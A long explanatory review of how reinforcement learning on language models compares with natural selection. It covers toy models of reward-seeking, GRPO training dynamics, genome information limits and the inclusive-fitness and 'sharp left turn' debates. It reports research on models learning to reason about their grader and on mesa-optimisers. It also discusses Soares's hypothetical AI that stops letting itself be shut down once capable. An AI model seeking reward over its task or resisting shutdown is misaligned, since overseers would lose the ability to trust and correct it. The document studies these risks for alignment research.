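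The main reply to Turner is that reward can strengthen reasoning about reward. If a model sometimes considers how the grader will judge its answer, and scores better when it does, the update makes such reasoning more common. *Physics of RL* concedes that a model could in principle earn the maximum reward from a memorised table of good actions, without representing reward. But it also cites cases where reasoning about reward emerged naturally during training.

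Turner's argument therefore shows that a model need not want reward just because reward trained it, but not that reward-seeking is unlikely. How likely it is depends on how often reward-seeking reasoning occurs to begin with, how much it helps, and how quickly the model could learn to do without it.

### A race between a general habit and local skill

*Physics of RL* turns these three quantities into a toy model. Let p be the probability that the model reasons about reward on a given attempt. Its average reward is $s_R$ when it does and $s_L$ when it doesn't. The post calls $s_L$ the local skill, because it comes from rules of thumb that work in one environment and may not carry over to others. The expected reward is

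$$J = p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_L$$

The model can improve both skills with practice, and each could eventually reach a perfect score. To keep p and the skills between 0 and 1, the post describes each with a logit. If z is the logit of p and y the logit of $s_L$, plain gradient ascent on J gives

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = a_z\,p(1-p)(s_R-s_L), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = a_y\,(1-p)\,s_L(1-s_L)$$

The constants $a_z$ and $a_y$ set how fast each quantity can change. The equation for $s_R$ has the same form as the one for $s_L$, with p in place of 1 − p, because the model practises each skill only on the attempts that use it. Reasoning about reward becomes more common as long as it scores better than the local skill, but the local skill improves at the same time.

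Suppose reasoning about reward initially occurs in 1 per cent of attempts and the local skill starts at 0.2. For simplicity, $s_R$ stays fixed at 0.8. If $a_z$ and $a_y$ are equal, p rises only from 1 per cent to 1.04 per cent before the local skill reaches 0.8 and reasoning about reward loses its advantage. For p to reach 50 per cent by then, $a_z$ would have to be 26 times $a_y$. The result depends heavily on the learning rule. If p followed the replicator equation and the local skill's rule stayed the same, equal constants would be just enough for p to reach 50 per cent in time.

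Training in more environments can change the outcome. Suppose that half of any increase in reasoning about reward in one environment carries over to each of the others, while local skills don't transfer. With N environments, the effective value of $a_z$ is multiplied by 1 + (N − 1)/2. In the example, reasoning about reward then reaches 50 per cent in time if there are at least 52 environments. If it starts at 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the minimum is 513. *Physics of RL* finds a similar pattern in its own calculations, where plotting the number of environments needed against the starting probability on logarithmic axes gives a nearly straight line.

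The post also describes simulations with up to 10,000 environments that differed in their starting skills, learning speeds and similarity to one another. Reward-seeking still increased with the number of environments, as long as it helped on average and transferred at least as well as the local skills.

In the toy model, the advantage of variety does not depend on extra computing power. Splitting a fixed amount of it among N environments slows every process by the same factor, so their relative speeds don't change and the same process wins, as long as training lasts long enough.

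But varied training favours any trait that transfers across tasks, and reward-seeking is only one candidate. A reader of *Physics of RL* gives the example of arithmetic, which probably generalises well and has nothing to do with reward. Careful checking and following instructions might also generalise well. The toy model's result is worrying only if reasoning about the grader transfers better than these skills or earns more reward.

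The toy model also assumes that the two skills are separate. In practice, a model that has worked out what the grader rewards still has to write the program, so reasoning about reward probably draws on local skill. According to *Physics of RL*, this would make reward-seeking more likely to win, since it would benefit whenever the local skill is practised. Another reader argues for the opposite conclusion. If reasoning about reward adds little itself, training might do better to improve the local skill directly, without the extra reasoning. The post proposes experiments that could help. Researchers would fine-tune language models to reason about reward at a chosen rate, measure how much this helps and how well it transfers, and then test whether the equations predict the result of training. Training on different numbers of environments would show whether variety lets a rarer habit win.

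In December 2026, Apollo Research and collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. They tested it on several models and in more than one reinforcement learning pipeline. They want to find which pressures make misaligned traits more common, so that developers can change those pressures instead of suppressing the traits.

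In the toy model, the probability p affects how much practice each kind of reasoning gets, so the model's state before reinforcement learning matters a great deal. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes these "rich-get-richer" dynamics. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, uses the same framework to distinguish between making the model better at a behaviour and strengthening the motivation behind it. Rewarding the behaviour does both, so developers should ask which one a change to training is meant to affect.

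### When the covariance has the wrong sign

All these models assume that a trait becomes more common if answers that have it score better. Lin, Fang and Yan (2026), in *Steepest Paths First*, found an exception in answer length. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, on mathematics problems with GRPO. Among its answers to the same question, longer ones were on average less likely to be correct, so from Price's covariance term we would expect answers to get shorter. Instead, their average length rose from 585 tokens to 964 in ten steps.

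Their explanation is that the model's outputs are much more sensitive to some changes in its weights than to others. Let $\mu_k$ be the sensitivity to a change in direction k, and let $z_k$ and $r_k$ measure how strongly that direction is associated with length and with reward. The covariance and the initial rate of change in length under plain gradient ascent are then

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \sum_k z_k r_k + \text{remainder}, \qquad \text{rate of change} = \sum_k \mu_k z_k r_k$$

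The remainder is the part of the relationship between length and reward that small changes to the weights can't express. The covariance counts every direction equally, whereas gradient ascent gives more weight to sensitive directions. Suppose one direction has sensitivity 10 and contributes +0.001 to the covariance, while another has sensitivity 1 and contributes −0.005. The covariance is −0.004, but length increases at a rate of 10 × 0.001 − 1 × 0.005 = 0.005.

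Lin and colleagues calculated the rate of change from the untrained model in three settings. The covariance was negative in all three. Where they measured it on separate halves of the questions, they give two estimates.

| Setting | Covariance of length and reward | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with room for working | −0.0042 | Longer | 585 to 964 tokens by step 10 |
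| Logic puzzles | −0.0026, −0.0056 | Longer | 3.2 times as long |
| Mathematics with at most 32 tokens | −0.0070, −0.0063 | Shorter | 28.8 to 8.0 tokens by step 5 |

The equation predicts the right direction in all three settings, but the covariance alone does so in only one. Lin and colleagues also calculated the effect of reducing the extra weight on sensitive directions, which brings the update closer to the natural gradient. This would remove 85 to 87 per cent of the predicted increase in length but keep 87 to 96 per cent of the predicted gain in accuracy. Most of the lengthening was therefore a by-product of how gradient ascent measures distance and wasn't necessary for earning more reward, at least at the start.

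The equation is less reliable for single steps. When Lin and colleagues reconstructed the first GRPO update on mathematics, its net effect was to make answers slightly shorter. They attribute the later growth in length to the sensitive directions, whose effects add up from step to step, while those of the many other directions don't do so consistently. The test also covered only three settings with one small model, and guessing would get all three signs right one time in eight.

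Other evidence supports the idea that training can amplify a habit the model already has. Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers, without rewards or correct solutions, to find the most sensitive direction in the model's weights. Moving the weights along this direction in a single step, whose size they chose using a trained model, made answers 4.2 times as long and raised accuracy on new mathematics problems by 13.77 percentage points. The full 40 steps of GRPO raised accuracy by 26.4 points, so about half of that gain was available from a habit the model had before training.

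Correlated traits can produce the same kind of unexpected response under Lande's equation. In the language model, it comes from differences in how sensitive the model is along different directions, which depend on the prompt. When the model had room for working, it was 8 times more sensitive along a direction that governs reasoning than along one that governs answer format, but with a limit of 32 tokens it was 60 times more sensitive along the format direction. The same weights can therefore respond to selection in opposite ways, depending on the task.

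### Strategies that crowd each other out

Answers can also affect one another through the weights they share. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, measure this with a coupling between each pair of answers:

$$K_{ij} = U_i^{\top}U_j, \qquad U_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i)$$

Here $\tau_i$ is one complete answer, and $U_i$ is the change in weights that would raise its probability fastest. If $K_{ij}$ is positive, rewarding answer j also makes answer i more likely. If it is negative, rewarding j makes i less likely. When answer j has reward weight $A_j$, the average effect of training on answer i is

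$$\frac{d\log \pi_i}{dt} = \sum_j \pi_j A_j K_{ij}$$

This becomes the replicator equation if $K_{ij}$ is −1 for any two different answers and $1/\pi_i - 1$ for an answer with itself. An answer's probability then rises only through its own reward, and rewards for other answers lower it in proportion to its current value. In a real network, rewarding one answer also raises the probability of related answers.

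Huang and colleagues use the couplings to define a strategy as a group of answers that training strengthens or weakens together. In tests on mathematics problems with Qwen-2.5-7B, answers that used the same method were much more positively coupled than answers that used different methods. So the groups roughly match what a person would call different ways of solving a problem.

The definition addresses an old difficulty with comparing training to evolution, which is identifying the units of selection. In *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026) started from "circuit Darwinism", in which circuits inside a network compete to survive gradient descent. He concluded that the hard part is deciding where one circuit ends and another begins, and proposed looking for whatever training selects together. Strategies meet that standard for answers to a single question, but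 they don't tell us whether the same circuit is at work when the model answers a different question, which we would need to know to call it a motive.

Huang and colleagues argue that competition between strategies can ruin a model. In their experiments with two model families and five training recipes, including GRPO with and without a KL penalty, accuracy rose and then fell abruptly. They prove that, under certain assumptions about the learning rate and answer length, training very probably concentrates nearly all the probability for each question on one strategy.

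That would do no harm if the surviving strategy worked, but their second theorem sets a lower bound on the number of usable strategies a model needs to reach a given accuracy across many questions. Training eventually pushes the number below the bound, and accuracy collapses. To check the bound, they looked at models with 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, and all of them satisfied it. This is a weak test, because it doesn't show that models fail when they have fewer strategies than the bound requires. They also found that collapsed models could no longer use other methods when prompted to, which is better evidence that the models had lost something valuable.

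A KL penalty can slow the concentration, but it need not stop it. If R is the reward for a strategy, β the strength of the penalty and $\nu^{\text{ref}}$ the original probability, the best compromise between reward and penalty is

$$\nu_i \propto \nu_i^{\text{ref}}\,e^{R_i/\beta}$$

If two strategies start out equally likely, the better one ends up with 73 per cent of the probability when its reward is higher by β, and 99.3 per cent when it is higher by 5β.

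Their remedy, Mesh Learning, uses another language model to suggest several methods for each training question, then trains on answers that use each method and penalises unequal progress between them. Compared with other training methods, this improved scores by up to 13.4 percentage points for Qwen models and 11.5 for Phi models. Natural populations can keep several types without such help when rarity is an advantage, as in rock-paper-scissors. In ordinary GRPO, a correct answer earns the same reward whether its method is common or rare, so the developers had to add a pressure for variety.

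## How does biological evolution differ from training in what it can learn and pass on?

Reinforcement learning changes the weights of the network that produced the behaviour, whereas natural selection changes the frequencies of genes, which have to build a new brain in each animal. That brain then learns for itself. Evolution and lifetime learning therefore both shape an animal's behaviour, and people disagree about which of them language model training resembles.

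### Four ways to match evolution with training

| Mapping | Counterpart of evolution | Counterpart of lifetime learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training as evolution | Training | Whatever the finished model does in use |
| Training as a lifetime | Engineers designing the training code | Training |
| Pretraining as evolution | Pretraining | In-context learning |
| Architecture search as evolution | A search over network designs | Training |

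In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes divides the analogy into three claims: that an outer algorithm, such as gradient descent, searches for an inner one; that the outer algorithm does most of the design work, so people may not understand the result; and that the inner algorithm is intelligent by itself, just as a person can answer a hard question without waiting for descendants to evolve. Byrnes doubts that all three will hold for human-level AI. He prefers an analogy in which the engineers take the place of evolution, the training code matches the genome, the training run matches a lifetime of learning, and the trained model matches the adult.

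Byrnes mainly argues that automated search is worth using to find programs that need little computation to run and are very hard to write by hand. An image classifier is a good candidate because a search can test it millions of times and it is extremely complicated. One run of a learning algorithm can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, and the principles behind it are fairly simple, so he thinks search is less suited to finding one. Byrnes concedes that GPT-3, an early large language model, was a learning algorithm of sorts that a search had produced, but he doubts that its kind of learning would be enough for human-level intelligence.

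Another mapping also uses that kind of learning. A language model can pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. Andrej Karpathy, an early member of OpenAI, told Patel in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (October 2025) that pretraining is a "crappy evolution". A zebra can run minutes after birth because evolution has built so much into it, and pretraining is the practical way to give a model a similar head start. But Karpathy is wary of comparing models to animals. He thinks pretraining produces something more like a ghost, because it imitates text that people have written.

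Patel objected that evolution supplies an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pretraining supplies the knowledge itself. Karpathy replied that pretraining does both, since a model absorbs facts and develops circuits for learning in context. He would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep those circuits.

Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, argues that training has to replace both evolution and lifetime learning, because an untrained network has none of an animal's innate abilities. He suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning". He also proposes optimising the design of networks, since evolution acts on the rules for wiring a brain. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small detector across a whole image, are an example of useful built-in wiring. Byrnes accepts that automated searches may help with design,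 but sees them as adjusting a few settings in an algorithm that people wrote.

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, compare the form of the two processes instead. They pair genetic inheritance with changes in synapses, natural selection with objective functions, and generations with training samples. Like Zador, they liken the genome to a network's architecture. Both processes fit an environment without representing the rules behind it, and what they produce can fail in other environments. In one demonstration, they trained a network with about 180,600 weights on points from a sine wave between −5 and 5. It predicted new points accurately within that range but failed outside it, much as an animal may die outside its habitat.

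Each mapping is partly right. Byrnes's correctly has people controlling the learning algorithm and the reward, but pretraining involves far more data than a childhood. Hasson and colleagues cite an estimate that a child hears several million words a year. At five million a year, a child would need about three million years to hear as many words as there were tokens in the K2 Team's pretraining data. Pretraining looks more like evolution in how much data it uses, but it stores what it extracts in the network that will use it, which evolution cannot do.

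### What fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record, so the whole genome holds at most

$$3.1\times10^9\times 2\ \text{bits}=6.2\times10^9\ \text{bits}\approx 775\ \text{megabytes}$$

(Patel's figure of three gigabytes would be right if each base took a whole byte.) Zador estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a list of all the connections would need

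$$10^{14}\times 37\ \text{bits}=3.7\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}\approx 460\ \text{terabytes}$$

That is about 600,000 times the capacity of the genome, even without recording how strong each connection is. The wiring of a very small nervous system can fit in a genome. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a list of those connections would fit in roughly seven kilobytes. Its wiring is largely the same from one individual to the next.

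For a larger brain, the genome has to contain rules for growing the wiring. These rules can be much shorter than a description of the wiring itself. For instance, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. A rule for changing connections in response to experience is also short, and lets the environment supply the details. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Rats innately avoid the smell of fox urine, and can learn from it which places to avoid. Byrnes describes the brain as having one system that learns and another that calculates the rewards the first learns from.

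This is why natural selection mostly shapes the behaviour of large-brained animals through drives and learning rules, rather than by setting individual synapses. A drive such as hunger takes little information to specify and remains useful when food moves or changes. The implications for the goals of trained models depend on which mapping one accepts.

Genes can pass on innate knowledge even though they can't store a complete list of connections, so Patel's claim that evolution does not really provide knowledge is too strong. Spiders are ready to hunt at birth. Deer mice raised by foster mothers of a related species still dig the burrows of their own species, so their genes must carry information about the shape of a burrow. Zador argues that selection favours innate abilities when they work as well as learned ones. If one species is born with 98 per cent of its adult ability and another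 needs a month to rise from 50 per cent to the same adult level, more of the first will survive that month. Selection favours learning when the environment changes too fast for innate behaviour to keep up, or when learning leads to better final performance.

Zador notes that one lungfish has a genome more than 40 times the size of ours, though even that would be about 15,000 times too small to list the human brain's connections. He suspects that a small genome may be an advantage because it forces evolution to reuse general designs. The wiring of the visual cortex, for example, closely resembles that of the auditory cortex. Zador calls the compression of a brain's wiring into a small genome the "genomic bottleneck". *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* turns this idea into an algorithm for lossy compression of a network's weights.

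Gradient descent has no such bottleneck, because it can change every weight in the network directly. At two bytes per weight, the largest K2 model takes up 758 gigabytes, almost a thousand times as much as a human genome. Training can therefore store the date of a particular battle as readily as a general rule.

Training also differs from evolution in what one generation can pass to the next. An animal's learned connections disappear when it dies, and its offspring start again from the genome and whatever they can learn from others. Developers can copy a model's weights exactly, fine-tune the copy, or merge several specialist models, as the K2 Team did. In-context learning is more like an animal's learning, because it is lost when the context is deleted unless someone saves the text or trains a model on it.

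### How much an update can teach

The information natural selection gets about an animal is the number of offspring it leaves. If that number can be anything from zero to seven, it carries at most three bits. The number also combines the effects of every gene with those of weather, disease and luck, so only comparisons between many animals can show whether one gene helped. By contrast, pretraining uses every batch of text to compute a separate slope for each of the model's billions of weights.

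The number of slopes overstates the difference, however, because the slopes can't contain more information about the world than the text they come from. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.01 provides 6.6 bits, whether the model has a thousand weights or a trillion. Patel estimates that Llama 3, with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, can store only about 0.07 bits per token in its weights. In-context learning uses about 320 kilobytes of working memory per token, 35 million times as much, but that figure measures storage rather than learning. Even with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, one token can carry no more than 18 bits.

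Reinforcement learning is closer to evolution because a pass-or-fail grade gives at most one bit of information about a whole answer, however long the model worked on it. Backpropagation can still calculate how each weight should change to make that answer more likely, but the grade doesn't show which steps deserved credit.

The usual estimate of how much information evolution can accumulate is very low. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* puts the limit at one bit per generation for an entire mammalian gene pool. This is because if half of all offspring die without reproducing, a type whose offspring all survive can at most double its share of the population, which amounts to one bit. Some selection also goes to removing mutations. If there is one copying error per hundred million bases, and removing each error takes one death, selection could maintain only about a hundred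 million bases, or 25 megabytes.

Later work suggests that these limits are too strict, because a single death can remove several harmful mutations at once and a single birth can spread several helpful ones. *The “New Synthesis”* argues that selection produces the largest number of favourable substitutions when it acts weakly on very many genes. Strong selection on a few genes works faster but changes only those genes. The advantage of weak selection holds only if the effects of genes roughly add up, since arbitrary interactions between genes make selection less efficient.

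*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* explains why earlier calculations gave lower figures. They ignored the role of chance, and so gave results that otherwise apply only to extreme selection, in which carriers of one variant are the only ones to reproduce. That yields just one bit per unit of selection cost, while weaker selection yields more. Population size matters too. According to *Selection As Noisy Channel*, the information gained in a generation is at most

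$$\tfrac12\ln(1+\mathrm{SNR})\ \text{nats}$$

where SNR is the ratio of signal to noise, which depends on the effective population size, and a nat is 1.44 bits. A ratio of 3 allows one bit and a ratio of 15 allows two, so each further bit requires about four times the ratio. Evolution can therefore learn more than one bit per generation, but adding more individuals soon brings diminishing returns.

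### Is natural selection inefficient?

Natural selection is slow, but it can still make good use of the information it gets. In October 2026, McGee and colleagues analysed selection using learning theory and found that it is asymptotically optimal for the basic problem facing a population. They measure its inefficiency by regret, which is how much less a lineage grows than a fixed mix of types would in the same environments.

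The simplest case has one type, A, whose fitness $w_A$ is always the highest. If A starts with a share $p_0$ of an asexual population and the average fitness in generation t is $\bar w_t$, each generation multiplies A's share by $w_A/\bar w_t$. Taking logarithms and adding up the generations gives

$$\sum_t \ln\frac{w_A}{\bar w_t}=\ln\frac{p_T}{p_0}$$

The left side is the regret compared with a lineage that consisted of A from the start. If A starts at one in 1,000 and takes over, the lineage ends up a thousand times smaller than the all-A lineage, so the regret is ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. The information gained, measured as the KL divergence between the final and the original population, is also 6.9 nats.

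The strength of selection does not affect this total. With a 10 per cent advantage, A takes about 145 generations to go from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the population. With a 20 per cent advantage, it takes about 76, but the population loses more growth in each generation. The total stops rising once A has taken over, so the average loss per generation then shrinks towards zero.

The geneticist Motoo Kimura found this one-for-one relationship in 1961, using a measure he called substitution load. McGee and colleagues found that his model did not match their experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*. Load is hard to interpret when the environment varies. Suppose one type doubles in wet years and only replaces itself in dry ones, while another does the reverse. If wet and dry years alternate, a population made up entirely of the right type each year would grow fourfold every two years, but the best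 fixed mix, half of each, would grow only 2.25-fold. Slow learning does not cause that gap, and regret leaves it out by comparing the population with a fixed mix.

Using this measure, McGee and colleagues prove that information gain can't exceed regret, even when the environment changes arbitrarily or a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Their experimental results are consistent with the bound. McGee and colleagues also report that, in variable environments, selection gains information more efficiently than comparable processes.

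Evolution is inefficient in the sense that an evolving population does worse than one that was already adapted. The biologist Joseph Felsenstein called selection "less efficient than divine intervention". But any learner that has to find the answer does worse than one that already knows it. A Bayesian who gave the right hypothesis a prior probability of one in 1,000 would also lose 6.9 nats of predictive accuracy compared with someone who had believed it from the start.

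The result covers how well selection uses differences among existing types, but much of evolution's slowness has other causes. Selection can't favour a useful type until blind mutation produces it, and in a finite population chance can then eliminate it. In the Moran model, where one individual reproduces and one dies at each step, a single mutant with a 10 per cent advantage disappears about 91 per cent of the time. Miller-Dickson, Rose and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating evolution as a learning algorithm*, compared this model with a Bayesian learner and found that the learner identified the fitter genotype faster, though its uncertainty fluctuated more. Gradient descent's advantage over evolution is mainly in finding new variants, because its changes aren't blind.

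### What evolution can learn in a reasonable time

In 2009 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a mathematical definition of what evolution can achieve. As *Statistical Queries and Statistical Algorithms* (2020) explains, the model treats an organism as a function r that responds to each situation x with −1 or +1. An ideal function f gives the best response. The organism's performance is

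$$\mathrm{Perf}(r)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,r(x)\big]$$

An organism that always responds correctly scores 1, one that guesses at random scores 0, and one that is right 75 per cent of the time scores 0.5. In each generation, a mutation procedure produces variants, and selection compares their performance over a limited sample of situations. Selection picks a clearly better variant if there is one, and otherwise one about as good as the parent. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some mutation procedure can get close to any function in the class while the numbers of generations, variants and samples grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem.

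Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that the evolvable classes of functions are exactly those that a program can learn from correlational statistical queries. *Classification Under Misspecification* (2020) defines such a query as a function G(x) with values between −1 and 1. The learner receives the average of G(x)f(x), accurate to within a tolerance τ, but never sees the correct value f(x) for any particular x.

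It is easy to prove that anything evolvable can be learned from these queries, because an organism's performance is itself such an average. *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) also sets out the converse, that anything learnable from these queries is evolvable. Feldman designed mutations whose success or failure answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a correlation is above 0.5. Seven such questions are enough to find a correlation to within 0.01, because each answer halves the range of possible values, which starts as −1 to 1. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) extends the equivalence to environments in which the ideal function changes slowly.

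In this model, the standard example of something evolution cannot learn is a parity function. There are 100 switches, and the right response depends on whether an odd or an even number of those in a hidden set are on. There are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible sets. Any two of them give the same response in exactly half of all situations, so an organism with the wrong set scores 0 even if it is right about 99 of the 100 switches. If τ is 0.001, a query can rule out at most a million sets, and finding the right one could take more than 10²⁴ queries. A program that sees individual examples needs only a little over a hundred of them, because each provides an equation and the program can solve the equations together.

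Gradient descent on the whole data set faces a similar limit. If h(x) is the network's output and the loss is half the average squared error, the downhill direction is

$$-\nabla L=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\nabla h(x)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\nabla h(x)\big]$$

Only the term containing f depends on the correct responses, and for each weight that term is a correlation of the kind Feldman's theorem describes. Backpropagation computes billions of these correlations at once, which is an enormous practical advantage, but it doesn't make parity learnable if the correlations are imprecise.

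Stochastic gradient descent can learn more than full gradient descent because it may use one example at a time. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that it can train a neural network to learn anything that some efficient algorithm can learn from examples, including parities. Full gradient descent can't do this when its gradients contain a small amount of noise, which may shrink as the problem grows, but no faster than polynomially. Without noise, the distant decimal places of the averaged gradient could still reveal individual examples. Stochastic gradient descent can learn parities despite some noise of this size.

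This universality result requires specially chosen starting weights that make the network carry out another learning algorithm as it trains. Developers start from random weights and average over large batches, and the theorem does not guarantee that this will succeed. An earlier paper by Abbe and Sandon, *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), identifies conditions under which stochastic gradient descent also fails to learn parity-type functions. Feldman's evolutionary algorithm is just as artificial, since he chose its mutations to imitate a learning program. Both theorems show what a well-designed process could learn, so they don't establish what ordinary training or natural evolution will learn.

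Valiant's limit also applies only to responses that evolution has to build in. A person who has never seen the switch puzzle can write down a hundred or so examples and solve the equations. No ancestor needed to know the answer, because evolution produced a brain that can learn from individual examples.

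## Does human evolution predict what goals a trained model will have?

Natural selection produced brains that learn, and people use them to pursue many things that do little for reproduction. The best-known argument from evolution to AI starts from this fact.

### The argument from inclusive fitness

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever raised our ancestors' inclusive genetic fitness.
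2. Humans do not aim at inclusive genetic fitness. They want food, sex, status and other things that used to go along with it.
3. When technology let people satisfy those wants at the expense of fitness, they did so, for instance by using contraception.
4. So a search that selects hard for one thing need not produce a mind that wants that thing.

Inclusive fitness has two parts, which Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, calls direct and indirect. Direct fitness comes from an organism's own offspring, and indirect fitness from helping others that carry the same genes. In the simplest case, a gene for helping relatives spreads if

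$$r\,b > c$$

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is ½, so a gene that costs its carrier one child and gives a sibling three more will spread, because 1.5 is greater than 1.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, made the argument long before large language models existed. In an essay on Read the Sequences, an archive of his older writing, he asks why selection for reproduction produced brains that enjoy sex with birth control.

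Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) apply this idea to machine learning in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call the training procedure a base optimiser. If training produces a network that itself searches through possible plans for ones that score well on some internal objective, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. Something can be well designed for a purpose without being an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a person searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself does no searching.

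In Hubinger and colleagues' biological example, natural selection is the base optimiser. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out rules that selection has favoured. Human brains search for ways to reach goals, so people can do things with no precedent in evolution, such as building computers or deciding not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues do not rely much on this comparison, which they call "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and do not expect to survive close scrutiny.

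Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the evolution analogy a larger role in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes the book's thesis that if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like current techniques, everyone will die. The book's *Resources for Chapter 4* gives the relevant chapter's title as "You Don't Get What You Train For" and lists the differences between gradient descent and natural selection among its topics. Critics quoted in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom* summarise the analogy as the claim that it will be as hard to predict what AIs will do once they have more power as it would have been to predict that humans would like ice cream or that peacocks would grow huge tails.

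### One example and the odds

The argument can support a modest claim or a strong one. The modest claim is that strong selection for something doesn't guarantee a mind that wants it. The example of humans is enough to prove this. Sotala criticises the argument's usual wording but accepts this version. A contributor to *Natural selection vs gradient descent* points out that other examples of learning would support it equally well.

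The strong claim is that training will probably produce the wrong goals, and humans are only one data point for it. No species has the goal of maximising its fitness, but only humans have the concept of fitness, so only they could have adopted the goal. If we start by treating every frequency from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely for how often a strong search produces a mind with a goal other than what the search selects for, one observed case raises our average estimate from 50 to 67 per cent, but the 95 per cent range still runs from 16 to 99 per cent. Even this update assumes that natural selection and gradient descent are samples from the same population, which critics deny.

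### The sharp left turn

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares also predicted how an AI's abilities will develop. He expects that at some point its skills will start to work far outside the situations it trained in, in fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology, while the good behaviour that training instilled fails to carry over. He calls this the "sharp left turn". His example is again humans, who reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. They also came to understand genetic fitness, but didn't start eating in order to increase it.

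Soares expects skills to carry over better than goals because many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately. These lessons are useful whatever a system wants, so learning them does not bring its goals closer to those of its developers. He imagines a company that trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, to avoid strip-mining in *Minecraft* and to answer moral questions correctly. The training works at first, but when the AI becomes capable enough to see that a shutdown would stop it from getting what it wants, it no longer allows itself to be removed as it was trained to.

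The story assumes that the company instilled a set of responses without a lasting aim behind them. Optimists reply that a preference can cover things its holder doesn't know how to do. A person who has no idea how to make a dangerous virus can still be against making one, and a model that has learned to want what people want could apply that preference to technologies nobody has invented. Both sides can accept that such an aim would be valuable, but they disagree about whether training produces one that survives when the model starts inventing new options for itself.

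### Was the human jump due to culture?

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that human abilities jumped for a reason that doesn't apply to AI. Other animals lose almost everything they have learned when they die, but humans got around this by teaching the next generation. Pope gives a rough calculation. If a brain makes two learning updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person makes

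$$2\times 20\times 365\times 86{,}400 \approx 1.26\ \text{billion updates}$$

in the time that natural selection makes one. If culture preserves one ten-thousandth of this learning, it advances about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution.

The calculation equates one update in one brain with a generation of selection across a whole population. It also ignores the overlap between what people learn and what their parents learned. But even large errors wouldn't change the conclusion, since culture would still be faster unless fewer than one update in a billion persisted.

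Pope says AI developers have no such store of wasted learning to recover. They put most of their computing power into one large run and keep the weights, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. Researchers have tried nested learning, but with far smaller gaps between the two levels. One method used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop than in its outer loop, and later work removed almost all of that inner-loop computation with little loss of performance. Developers do train new models from scratch, but each generation uses so much more computing power than the last that reusing the old computation would speed up progress far less than culture did for humans.

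Some critics doubt that culture was such a sudden release. Many animals pass on more than genes, through imitation, teaching, inherited microbes or changes to their surroundings, such as beaver dams. If getting around the genome is so useful, it's odd that so much remained to be gained. The answer is that these older channels have a fixed capacity. Suppose genes accumulate g units of useful information per generation and the other channels can hold C units in total. After t generations, the species has

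$$I(t) = g\,t + C$$

A larger C raises the line without making it steeper. Human culture could keep growing, so what each generation learned added to the slope.

Pope has a related objection to the argument about goals, which is that each person is a separate training run. Natural selection shaped the brain's rewards and learning rules, and each person then learns from their own surroundings. People often describe humans instead as having trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to the modern one. On Pope's account, an ancient hunter and a modern office worker are two runs on different data, so the differences in their behaviour are weak evidence of how one trained model will behave when its inputs change.

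This correction is fair, but it doesn't cover every case. Many people who were already adults when the contraceptive pill became available in 1960 chose to take it. They had formed their wants before they had that option, even if their brains were still learning.

Pope argues that to repeat the human case, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. He considers this an obviously dangerous design.

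### Replies to Pope

Mowshowitz (2023), in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, objects that these conditions are stricter than necessary. An inner learner that arises by accident is as dangerous as one built on purpose, and it needs only enough of an advantage to escape control, not a billionfold one. Supervision may also fail. Selection has acted on human cultures all along, for instance by limiting the growth of celibate religious orders, but has not kept culture in line with reproduction.

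Mowshowitz isn't comforted by the point about separate training runs either. He argues that if a mind's goals depend so heavily on its data, training conditions and abilities at the time, developers should worry, because they keep changing all three.

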